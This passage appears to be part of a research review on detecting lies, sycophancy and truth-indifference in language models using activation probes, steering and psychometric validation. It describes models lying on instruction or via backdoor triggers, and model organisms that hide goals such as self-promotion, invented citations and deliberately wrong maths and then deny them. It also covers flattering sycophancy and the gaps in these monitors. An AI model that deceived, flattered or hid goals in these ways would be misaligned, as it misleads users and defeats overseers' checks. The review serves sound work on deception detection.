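The last step is to test the probe on new topics, since it might only have learned facts about cities. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons, and in the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, these probes correctly classified over 95 per cent of statements about Spanish vocabulary.

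### The early probes and what became of them

Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that small neural networks could classify statements as true or false from a model's activations, even on new topics, but their method later failed on sentences containing "not". Burns and co-workers searched, without truth labels, for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. They often reached over 80 per cent accuracy, but a later reconstruction on another model did little better than chance. Marks and Tegmark also trained on negated statements and concluded that large models have a fairly general truth direction, but later studies have found it less general than it seemed. Bürger and co-workers proposed in 2024 that truth occupies two dimensions, a general one and one that reverses when a sentence is negated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions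 in LLMs*, found that this describes only a temporary stage in the model's computation. At layer 7, the reversing dimension explains .38 of the variation related to truth and the general one .1. At layer 12, which Bürger's team had analysed, each explains about .33, and by the middle layers the general one dominates.

### Truth, or something that goes with it

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reported the failures on negation in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. The probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of scientific facts correctly, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated ones, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 per cent.

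Their reconstruction of the method without labels failed for a different reason. That method trains a probe to minimise

L = (1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of truth that the probe gives to a statement and its negation. The first term is small if the two add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident about one of them. But a probe that gives .99 to every sentence without "not" and .01 to every sentence with it scores only .0001, although it is right half the time. At the model's last layer, the rebuilt probes did almost exactly this, averaging .968 for plain sentences and .035 for negated ones.

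Better training data can fix the trouble with "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann think there is a more basic problem. Researchers can train a probe only on statements they can label with confidence. Among such statements, the true ones are usually also widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe might detect any of these properties instead of truth. Adding common misconceptions to the data helps separate truth from popular belief, but separating truth from expert acceptance is harder because researchers usually rely on experts' agreement to label the statements.

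Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model treats as true. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares.

Marks and Tegmark ruled out the possibility that their truth probes were only detecting how plausible a text sounds. The plausible ending of a negated statement is often false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2 70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true negated statements from false ones, while truth probes did much better. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate truth from common belief.

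A more general check is to ask how much of the result a simple reading of the words would explain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor, and the best possible prediction from the full input the ceiling. The share of the available room that a probe fills is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of .9, a score of .6 gives U = .67 if the floor is 0 but only .25 if it is .5. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, on subjects including geography and truth. Some of their claims held up, but the text alone largely explained others.

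### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four conditions for an internal state to count as a belief. A model can meet each condition to some degree.

- **Accuracy**: the state usually marks true statements as true, on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence**: it gives consistent verdicts on rewordings, negations and combinations of statements.
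- **Uniformity**: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- **Use**: the model relies on it when working out what to write.

Neither accuracy nor coherence alone is enough to show that a probe reads truth. A probe that reads common belief would be accurate on most test questions, and one that reads "true according to most textbooks" would assign opposite labels to many statements and their negations. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because a model might track truth differently in each subject, and then no single probe could read it.

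Real models meet the coherence condition only roughly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact probabilistic coherence in their representations, though it argues that approximate coherence is still useful. Behaviour also provides some support for attributing beliefs to models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs.

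### How far truth directions reach

Researchers have tested uniformity the most. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in capable models, where probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and on statements about a supplied passage. Poulis and colleagues then varied how much work a statement requires. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B. An AUROC of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

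| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities (layers 4–10) | The same, with "not" | About 0 |
| One-step arithmetic (layer 25) | Simple facts about cities | .96 |
| Counting among two cities (layer 25) | Counting among five cities | .57 |
| Counting among five cities (layer 25) | Counting among five cities | .82 |
| Two-step arithmetic (layer 25) | Three-step arithmetic | Below .65 |

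The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of layer. From layer 4 onward, the probe for city locations was almost perfect on its own topic, but it classified the negated versions backwards until the middle layers. The probes also did badly on statements that required the model to track several intermediate results, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names.

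Adding instructions also changed the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth directions for simple facts were nearly perpendicular to the original ones in many layers. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore be inaccurate when applied to a chatbot that is answering a question.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others. But it scored only about .55 on sycophantic answers, where the model had dropped its original answer to a science or mathematics question after a user with a supposed PhD preferred another.

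The probe's failure on sycophantic answers is a serious gap for detecting bullshit, since pleasing the listener is a common reason for bullshitting. The model may have come to represent the false answer as true, leaving no concealed truth for the probe to find. Or it may have represented the answer as false in a way the probe could not read. Ying and colleagues favour the second explanation because a probe trained on all the material, including sycophantic answers, did well on everything. But a probe trained on labelled examples of sycophancy may learn to detect the sycophantic context rather than the falsehood.

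They also found that probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophancy better before developers turned the models into chatbots (.74) than afterwards (.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and .59 for the 8-billion-parameter one). Training a model to please people may therefore make its sycophantic answers harder for these probes to detect.

In another test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and labeled true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. On these labels, a probe that still tracked literal truth should score close to 0, and one that tracked compliance with the user should score close to 1. The truth probes scored near chance, so they seem to have tracked neither under this instruction.

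A long conversation can even reverse a truth direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. False answers to new questions then registered as more factual than true ones. They trained a second probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that opposite-day prompts no longer reversed its readings. The readings still reversed during a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and during one in which the model ended up calling itself a god. The reversals affected only questions on the topic of the conversation, while readings for basic science stayed roughly the same.

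The same thing happened when the researchers replayed a conversation that another model had written, but a story clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations change with the role the model is playing. Playing a salesman might then lead a model to represent "the headphones are waterproof" as true during the sale, and the probe would misclassify the role-play as sincere belief.

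Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how added context, such as a fact-check, rotates truth directions. They told four models to support or refute each statement, and took *v*, the activations for the true response minus those for the false one, with and without the context. The angle between the two versions is

θ = arccos( v₁·v₂ / (|v₁| |v₂|) )

The angle between *v₁* and *v₂* was close to 90 degrees in early layers and smallest in the middle ones, but never 0. However, swapping the labels "true" and "false" reverses both *v₁* and *v₂* and leaves the angle unchanged, so the angle does not depend on which statements are true. The study therefore shows how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, which may not be a difference in what the model treats as true.

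When Dies and colleagues included invented statements in the prompt, models rejected many true statements in their replies. To test their probes, the researchers instead relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained the probes, and the typical rate of rejection stayed below 8 per cent. This low rate shows that the probes were stable, but not that the models' beliefs survived the misleading prompt, because the probe test did not include that prompt.

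### What a reading says about the speaker

Suppose a probe reads a chatbot's activations while the chatbot tells a customer that a pair of headphones is waterproof. If the probe is accurate and classifies the claim as false, the chatbot represents the truth internally, which rules out ignorance and honest error. But the probe can't distinguish a chatbot that is lying from one that is ignoring the headphones' specification, because both represent the truth.

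If the probe finds no sign of the truth either way, the chatbot may be guessing, or the probe may be at fault. In the counting task, for example, the probe trained on two cities scored only .57 on statements about five cities, which suggested that Llama had almost no information about which were true. The probe trained on five cities scored .82, which showed that Llama did have this information. Before concluding that a model is ignorant, an experimenter should check that the probe works on similar questions that the model can answer, in the same kind of conversation.

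A truth probe also cannot detect deception when a speaker misleads without saying anything false, because even a perfect probe would correctly mark the statement as true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, reports that some open models can reliably deceive in this way.

### Changing the record to see whether the answer changes

Researchers can test whether a model uses its record of the truth by altering that record and checking whether the model's output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain. If shifting the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" makes the model recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably using that record. This intervention comes close to the counterfactual test that Stokke and Fallis proposed for people, because it changes what the speaker takes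 to be true while keeping the question and the incentive the same.

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where in the model to intervene. They asked LLaMA-2 13B to label the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE. They then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and layer at a time. Some of the copied activations that made the model more likely to answer TRUE were at the end of the sentence, where the model could have represented whether the whole statement was true.

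They then added a truth direction to the activations at this place for false statements about Spanish words, and subtracted it for true ones. For the false statements, they measured the effect as

E = (D* − D₀) / (D₁ − D₀)

where D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over false statements (D₀), true statements (D₁) and false statements after the change (D*). If these were −.8, .8 and .4, the effect would be 1.2/1.6, or .75. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true just as confidently as it labels real truths.

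| Source of the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with and without "not" | Difference of means | .85 | .97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 |
| Numbers, "larger than" only | Difference of means | .71 | .79 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | .26 | .53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | .70 | .54 |

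This is good evidence that the model uses something along these directions, and that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses the probe's direction. The difference-of-means direction changed the labels far more than the logistic regression direction did, although the two classified Spanish statements about equally well. It is less clear that the model was using truth. The direction found from likely and unlikely text had a large effect, although it classifies truth badly. Truth and plausibility correlate at .95 for statements about Spanish words, so changing how plausible a statement seems could produce much of the same effect.

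Ying and colleagues found much smaller effects when they altered Llama 3.1 8B's activations as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log ratio of these probabilities by .05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5 per cent. The general truth direction lowered the log ratio by .07. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones that is useful to an observer but that the model doesn't rely on. If so, the direction that works best for monitoring may be the weakest evidence of whether the model uses truth when it answers.

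Lampinen and colleagues report that shifting activations along the same direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends several controls, including paraphrases, matched statements with reversed labels, and changes of the same size in random directions. If a random change alters the answers just as much, the effect comes from disturbing the model in general rather than from the chosen direction.

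Marks and Tegmark asked the model to judge truth, and Ying and colleagues asked it factual questions. Both changed the model's internal record of what is true, but neither gave the model a reason to mislead. An experimenter would also have to make the change while the model is trying to sell something to a customer. If the change altered what the model says when asked directly but not its sales pitch, the record would control its direct answers but not what it tells customers.

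Even that would not separate the liar from the indifferent assistant, because both say "yes" to the customer whether or not the headphones are waterproof. Herrmann and Levinstein make the related point that a deceiver needs true beliefs as much as an honest speaker does but uses them differently. The forced-choice test is better suited to telling the two apart. Suppose the options are four full statements and B is correct. The experimenter shifts the activations at the end of B towards "false" and those at the end of C towards "true". A model that was avoiding the truth should start avoiding C and sometimes choose B, while an indifferent one should choose as it did before.

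## Probes that separate a knowing denial from an ignorant one

A probe trained on facts about cities is little help when a chatbot replies "I do not know the answer", because that reply can be a lie or the truth. In Liars' Bench, Llama 3.3 70B gave exactly this reply to 190 questions on hazardous subjects, lying in 78 cases and telling the truth in 112. The wording is identical in both cases, but a probe might tell them apart if the model's activations depend on whether it has the answer.

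### Denials that share their wording

A detector can score well on this dataset without responding to what the model knows. In Llama's full set, nearly all the lies (125 of 139) deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A rule that flags every denial therefore catches 90 per cent of the lies and clears 93 per cent of the honest answers. The AUROC of such a yes-or-no rule is the average of the two shares:

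(125/139 + 1,865/2,000) / 2 = .916

Al Zami and colleagues found that one of their detectors worked much like this rule. They had the model play characters who know an answer but deny it, such as an "amnesiac witness", and honest characters, such as an "honest novice". They subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. The resulting direction scored .919 on the full set, but at the benchmark's usual threshold it flagged 88 per cent of the lies, 95 per cent of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

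On the 190 identical replies, the same direction scored .712. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best 2.5 per cent scored above .733, so a detector has to beat that figure here rather than .5. Random directions can score this high probably because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, so their activations differ in ways unrelated to honesty.

### A direction for knowing the answer

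Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction from knowledge itself, without using any lies.

1. An AI assistant wrote 60 general questions that Llama can answer and 60 that nobody can, about private or unrecorded details of real places.
2. The researchers put each question into the benchmark's format, with four options and a request to say only whether the model knows the answer.
3. They wrote the reply for the model. Every question got the same two denials, one at a time, which made 240 readings.
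4. They averaged the activations over each reply and, as with a truth direction, took the difference between the means of the two groups.

Both groups have the same replies, so the wording cancels out. A new denial gets a high score if its activations resemble those that follow a question the model can answer. The table shows how well this direction separated lies from honest denials with the same wording (for Gemma, only the same opening sentence).

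| Model | Lies / honest denials | Knowledge direction | Score a random direction can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 494 / 729 | .840 | .755 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78 / 112 | .793 | .733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 435 / 128 | .602 | .584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34 / 85 | .585 | .622 |

The Mistral result is the strongest, with the most replies and a clear margin at all 16 depths the researchers tried. Llama's margin is also fair, but it is less secure than it looks because its 95 per cent interval runs from .728 to .852. For Qwen, the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest denial only 60 per cent of the time. Gemma's replies include too few lies to show whether the probe can separate them from honest denials.

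A more conventional probe was trained on pairs of statements that a model made when told to be honest or to deceive. It scored .779 on the same Llama replies, about as well as the knowledge direction. On Mistral it scored .766, clearly worse than the knowledge direction.

The main doubt is that the direction may partly reflect what kind of question came before the denial, since a simple text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95 per cent of the time. With a second, more closely matched set of questions, the classifier was still right 86 per cent of the time, and the new direction was almost the same as the old one. In the test itself, the lies and the honest denials also answer different questions, and the questions Llama can't answer may simply look harder. The direction's success in that test still counts in its favour, because the honest denials there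 concern questions that have answers, while those used to build it concerned unanswerable questions. The researchers conclude that their result is consistent with the direction tracking what the model knows but does not establish it.

A real signal of knowledge might not show that the model has the true answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has stored, and that some false answers involve much the same recall as true ones. A model that confidently remembers the wrong answer could then look as knowledgeable as one that remembers the right one. If the model with the wrong answer said "I do not know", it would be misreporting its own state, but it would not be concealing the true answer, because it doesn't have it.

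Al Zami and colleagues also ran a test on the benchmark's model organism that knows a user's gender and denies it. Its lies and its honest replies are all denials, though on different topics. They rebuilt the knowledge direction inside the trained model. On the Llama version, it scored .861, compared with .824 for the best random directions. On the Mistral version, it scored .440, which is worse than chance.

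They also ran the same transcripts through the original Llama, which has no such secret. A detector that does equally well there must be responding to the text. On the gender transcripts the score fell to .629, so some of the signal came from the trained model. But the benchmark's other organisms, which lie when a trigger appears, failed this check. With one trigger, a greeting, the direction scored .943 in the trained model and .937 in the original, because the trigger is visible in the prompt.

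The researchers also changed Llama's activations, though they call the results only suggestive. When they subtracted the knowledge direction while Llama answered questions about hazardous subjects, its denials rose from 5 to 70 per cent, although it still gave the answers when asked for them. Random changes of the same size raised denials by 10 points at most. Adding the direction had no usable effect, and neither change affected results on general knowledge questions. If the finding holds up, the direction affects what Llama reports about its knowledge but not the knowledge itself.

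These methods do not yet make a usable lie detector. Al Zami and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of the honest answers in a dataset. Across all the benchmark's kinds of lie, the best of six detectors then caught 47 per cent of Llama's lies, 43 per cent of Gemma's, 23 per cent of Mistral's and 3 per cent of Qwen's. The knowledge direction alone never caught more than 21 per cent. A probe can also rank answers well but miss the lies at a given threshold. The conventional probe had an AUROC of .936 on Llama's full set of knowledge questions, yet it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which depends on answers to ordinary instructions.

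### The naive liar

A cleaner comparison would keep the question and reply the same and change only what the model knows. Nyoma (2026) attempted this in *Rift*, using false answers instead of denials. The main experiment used two versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with 117 million and 345 million parameters. It used 25 simple facts for training and 20 for testing.

Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2 to answer questions correctly, except when a trigger came first, and then to answer wrongly. A second copy, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. The first copy is assumed to still encode the correct answer when it gives a false one, and the naive liar to have none. Since both copies' answers are equally wrong after the trigger, any difference between them should come from the first copy's conflict between the correct answer and the false one.

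To measure conflict, Nyoma treated the activations at each layer as a table with one row per token. A standard decomposition splits such a table into simple patterns and gives the size of each, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The residual rank is the share that remains after the eight largest:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

A high value means a few patterns cannot summarise the activations, which Nyoma takes as a sign of competing structure. The averages over all layers were as follows.

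| Model | First copy, no trigger (correct) | First copy, with trigger (wrong) | Naive liar (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | .076 | .165 | .077 |
| GPT-2 medium | .082 | .178 | .078 |

The triggered lies score 2.1 to 2.3 times as high as the naive liar's errors. Nyoma concludes that the measure tracks conflict with knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that it detects the trigger in the prompt. Only the condition with the trigger has a raised score. The two conditions without it score almost the same, although one gives right answers and the other wrong ones.

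The trigger could raise the score just by making the prompt longer. A table with *n* rows has at most *n* patterns, so a text of eight tokens or fewer always scores 0. If all the patterns were the same size, a ten-token text would score 1 − 8/10 = .20 and a twelve-token text 1 − 8/12 = .33. Real patterns differ a lot in size, but adding a few tokens to a short question would probably still raise the score, whatever the model knew. To check, one could train another naive liar that answers wrongly both with and without the trigger. If its score also doubled when the trigger appeared, knowledge would not explain the increase.

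Nyoma did control for length, but on a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and without a naive liar. The lies came from a role-play instruction, which is longer than a plain question. Padding the plain questions to the same length raised their score from .160 to .179, closing about a quarter of the gap to the lies' .238, and all 20 lies still scored higher than their honest counterparts. But the padding was the word "Note:" repeated, which is less varied than real instructions of the same length and would be expected to raise the residual rank less.

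The two copies of GPT-2 also may not have differed in knowledge as intended. The naive liar began as an ordinary GPT-2 and may have kept facts from its original training. Nyoma could read the correct answer from the middle layers of the triggered copy only 5 to 15 per cent of the time, although this method often works poorly on GPT-2.

The paper's best comparison with ignorance comes from Phi-3-mini, a newer model with 3.8 billion parameters. Its honest answers scored .117 on average, its errors on questions it didn't know scored .198, and its instructed lies scored .300, with no overlap between the lies and the other two groups. However, the lies again followed a longer prompt. On the smallest Qwen model, honest errors also scored higher than correct answers (.208 against .176), so the measure partly reflects uncertainty. The naive liar is still a useful idea for a control, because it gives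 the same false answer as a liar but out of ignorance, though GPT-2 with a visible trigger is a poor test of it.

### One denial from two models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with much larger models and a better probe. It used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each with a hidden goal that it denies when asked. Cooney, Africa and Irving built seven of them. One invents citations on AI safety questions, and another calls itself "PRISM-4" and favours itself whenever someone compares AI assistants. If two versions deny having a goal that only one of them has, that one's denial can be a lie while the other's is honest.

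The probe is a small neural network that reads six of the model's layers across the last question and reply. The researchers trained it on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation itself shows whether the final statement is true, for instance because the model misreports a tool's output. To test a denial, they deleted the model's written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in "Yes." and "No." in turn. The score is the difference between the probe's two readings. In the test with two versions and one goal, the score had an AUROC of .995. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the lies and 3 per cent of the honest denials.

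With only two models, any constant difference between them could produce such a result. A second test rules this out by taking the lies and the honest denials from the same model, which answers questions about its own goal and about the other models' goals. The lies and denials then answer different questions, whereas the first test used the same questions for both, so each test controls for a difference that the other does not. The table gives the second test's results for the probe and for a baseline that needs no probe.

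| Hidden behaviour | Probe, AUROC | Model's own answer, AUROC | Lies the probe caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs | 1.00 | .99 | 94% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | .94 | .92 | 50% |
| Flatters people who seem to work at Anthropic | .91 | .85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | .91 | .86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | .90 | .91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | .83 | .96 | 25% |
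| Assumes the user is a woman | .81 | .97 | 48% |
| Gets maths wrong in English | .63 | .72 | 5% |

The last column uses a threshold that flags 2 per cent of each model's honest denials. The .995 result came from the Bird Labs model, the easiest of the eight, so it should not be taken as typical. The labels may also make the task easier. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a lie only if another AI model found deception in the written reasoning, and an honest denial only if it found none. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it leaves out lies where the written reasoning doesn't reveal the deception.

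The baseline is surprisingly good. The researchers asked the same question, "Did you respond truthfully?", and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers:

score = log P("No") − log P("Yes")

Across the eight models, the median AUROC was .91 both for reading the activations and for reading the output probabilities, so in this test the activations added little. A model may still answer "Yes" after nearly every lie, but "No" becomes slightly more likely than after an honest reply. The question is far more specific than a questionnaire item about how often one exaggerates, which may be why the answer is more informative.

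The Bird Labs case comes closest to changing only what the model takes to be true of itself. The model's instructions say whether the customer is on an enterprise or a free plan, and are otherwise identical. The model recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 questions about graphics processors, and to free customers in none of 159. It denied having the goal to both groups. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to enterprise customers and 2 per cent of those to free customers. However, it still scored the denials to free customers higher than the model's other honest denials about three quarters of the time. Either the probe responds partly to the topic, or the model keeps some trace of the goal when it isn't acting on it.

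The maths model was the hardest case. The probe's AUROC rose from .63 to .93 when the conversation first showed the model answering a maths question wrongly, so Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal until it has acted on one. Another possible reason for the rise is that the researchers trained the probe on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, and a wrong answer followed by a denial of underperforming is close to such a contradiction.

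The paper explicitly aims to detect statements the model believes to be false, not the intention to deceive, so its probe, like a truth probe, cannot distinguish liars from indifferent speakers.

### Lying and flattery in the same attention heads

Researchers can also try to find the parts of a network that produce a falsehood. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

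Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about simple facts. When it had to lie about the capital of Australia, its middle layers already pointed to "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. The researchers blocked connections and found that these tokens collect the subject of the question at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the answer reads the result at around layer 13. Llama did not use the formatting tokens this way when it told the truth.

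When the model was instructed to lie, switching off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced its false answers to about the level of its ordinary mistakes. This is good evidence that instructed lying depends on mechanisms that ordinary error does not. But some of the 12 heads may only carry information about the word "lie" from the prompt to the answer, and a model that misleads customers without being told to lie might not need them.

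The definitions in Huan and colleagues also leave no room for indifference. They are

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | reason to lie)

and the researchers apply the second to questions whose answers the model knows. A "reason to lie" can be an explicit instruction or a role such as a salesperson who must sell at any cost. The assistant who has read the specification and says "yes" to everything would count as a liar.

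Flattery is a better place to look for indifference, because nobody tells the model to say anything false. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asks whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake has missed it or has noticed it and agreed anyway. Pandey ranked the attention heads of twelve open models twice, using different facts each time. One ranking was based on how much each head's output changed between users with right and wrong beliefs, and the other on how much it changed between plain true and false statements.

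In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15, where chance would give about one (15 × 15 / 208). Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 per cent. When Pandey switched off the shared heads in Gemma, the model agreed with wrong beliefs 81 per cent of the time instead of 28, but its accuracy in judging plain statements hardly changed (69 and 70 per cent). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that "the model registers the user is wrong, and agrees anyway".

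The first conclusion fits Gemma's results, but accuracy on another model, Qwen3-8B, was 50 per cent both before and after. Guessing would give the same score on true-or-false questions, so that result can't show that any knowledge survived. The rankings don't fully support the second conclusion, because they average over all conversations in which the user was wrong, and Gemma resisted in 72 per cent of those. The signal that something is wrong could come mostly from the conversations where Gemma objected. Measuring it only in the conversations where the model gave in would be a more direct test.

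Some evidence suggests that the signal can exist without controlling the answer. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B differ only in their later training. Agreement with wrong beliefs fell from 39 per cent in the former to 3.5 per cent in the latter, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. The training changed how the model responded to a mistake much more than it changed these heads. This fits Ying and colleagues' suggestion that sycophantic models still represent the truth in a form that ordinary truth probes miss.

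Pandey found that in seven models, 25 to 74 per cent of the top attention heads for lying on instruction were also top heads for flattery. This overlap may help someone who wants a single detector for both, but it makes these heads less promising for telling a liar from a speaker who doesn't care what's true. Pandey uses "lying" only for a measurable difference between true and false assertions and makes no claim about intent.

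### Whether any of these models knew the truth and disregarded it

The studies that include ignorance all compare a speaker who knows the answer with one who doesn't. None includes a model that researchers have shown to know the truth and be indifferent to it. An older scheme in *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) has the same gap. It sorts answers into four states by whether the model has the knowledge and whether it expresses its state honestly. A model that has the knowledge but "fails to express it honestly" is in the same state whether it is hiding the answer or ignoring it.

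The denials in Liars' Bench may even be a mixture of the two, if some are refusals that Llama gives to any question that looks dangerous enough. Suppose Llama denied knowing the answers to 100 such questions but actually knew 60 of them. A perfect knowledge probe would correctly flag 60 denials as false and clear the other 40. But it would give the same readings for a liar who hid those 60 answers on purpose and was honest about the other 40, so the readings wouldn't show that Llama's denials had no connection with what it knew.

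The flattering models in Pandey's study are closer to the missing case, if they register the user's mistake. Pandey's phrase "registered but overridden" covers two kinds of model. One agrees with users whether they are right or wrong, and is indifferent to the truth in this sense. The other detects the mistake but withholds its objection to keep the user happy, so it is concealing what it knows.

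A probe could also check whether the shopping chatbot from Liang and colleagues still encodes the correct fact in its activations when it tells the customer something else. Its answers fit both selective lying and frequent disregard for the facts, so a researcher would need separate evidence of which it was before using the chatbot as an example of indifference.

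## Validating a test of truth-indifference

Psychologists usually check what a new questionnaire measures by testing people whose condition they already know, or by measuring the same trait in several ways and seeing whether the results agree. Researchers could use both methods to validate a test of truth-indifference in language models.

### Known groups

In the known-groups method, researchers give a test to people who have a trait and people who lack it, and check that the average scores differ. StrokEngine's *Known groups method* gives the example of a depression scale, on which people with depression should score higher than people without it. Curtis and Hart compared such groups for the lying scale, but the Bullshitting Frequency Scale was developed without a group of known bullshitters.

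If an indifferent model scores higher than a sincere one on a test of truth-indifference, the test may only be counting false answers. The comparison therefore has to include models that give false answers because they are ignorant, mistaken or trying to deceive. Similarly, a depression scale that separates patients from healthy people might only measure tiredness, and one way to find out is to include tired people who are not depressed.

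### Two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, they recommend measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Suppose researchers score many models for truth-indifference and for ignorance, once from the models' answers and once from their activations. The figures here are invented, and the ones in brackets are reliabilities.

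| | Indifference, answers | Ignorance, answers | Indifference, activations | Ignorance, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference, answers | (.90) | | | |
| Ignorance, answers | .30 | (.88) | | |
| Indifference, activations | .60 | .12 | (.85) | |
| Ignorance, activations | .10 | .55 | .25 | (.87) |

The two measures of indifference use different methods but correlate at .60, which is evidence of convergent validity. This correlation is higher than every correlation between indifference and ignorance, whether the methods differ (.10 and .12) or match (.30 and .25), which is evidence of discriminant validity. With three or more traits, Campbell and Fiske also want the correlations among the traits to follow a similar pattern under each method.

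A simple model shows what goes wrong with a single method. Suppose each score is

score = a × trait + m × method + noise

where all the parts are unrelated and the scores and components are standardised. Two measures of the same trait by different methods then correlate at a², and two different traits measured by the same method correlate at m². If *a* is .8 and *m* is .5, these are .64 and .25. If the values are the other way round, so are the correlations, and a researcher with only one method would mistake the .64 for a close link between the traits.

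Campbell and Fiske found that strong method effects were common. In one early study of schoolchildren, pupils' ratings of their classmates' honesty correlated at .74 with their ratings of the same classmates' courtesy, but at only .12 with a word-association test of honesty. The association test had a reliability of only .38, but correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises the .12 to only about .22. Littrell and colleagues measured both bullshitting and lying by questionnaire, so they could not tell how much of the correlation between the two came from the shared method.

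*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* gave 25 language models a questionnaire about chatbot habits such as caution and wordiness. The questionnaire had excellent reliability, with alphas of at least .93, but the models' self-ratings correlated at only .09 on average with people's ratings of their answers. People and AI judges agreed with each other at .51. On one trait, responsiveness, self-ratings correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings and .18 with people's. Agreement between two methods can therefore be misleading if both rely on language models, which may share an idea of what a good assistant is like.

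For language models, *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix whose methods are a direct question, a paraphrase, a translation and a change of persona. These would show how much a score depends on wording. But the methods are rather similar, because all four rely on what the model writes, and a model that consistently hid its knowledge would appear ignorant under each. A matrix for indifference needs at least one method that doesn't rely on the model's replies.

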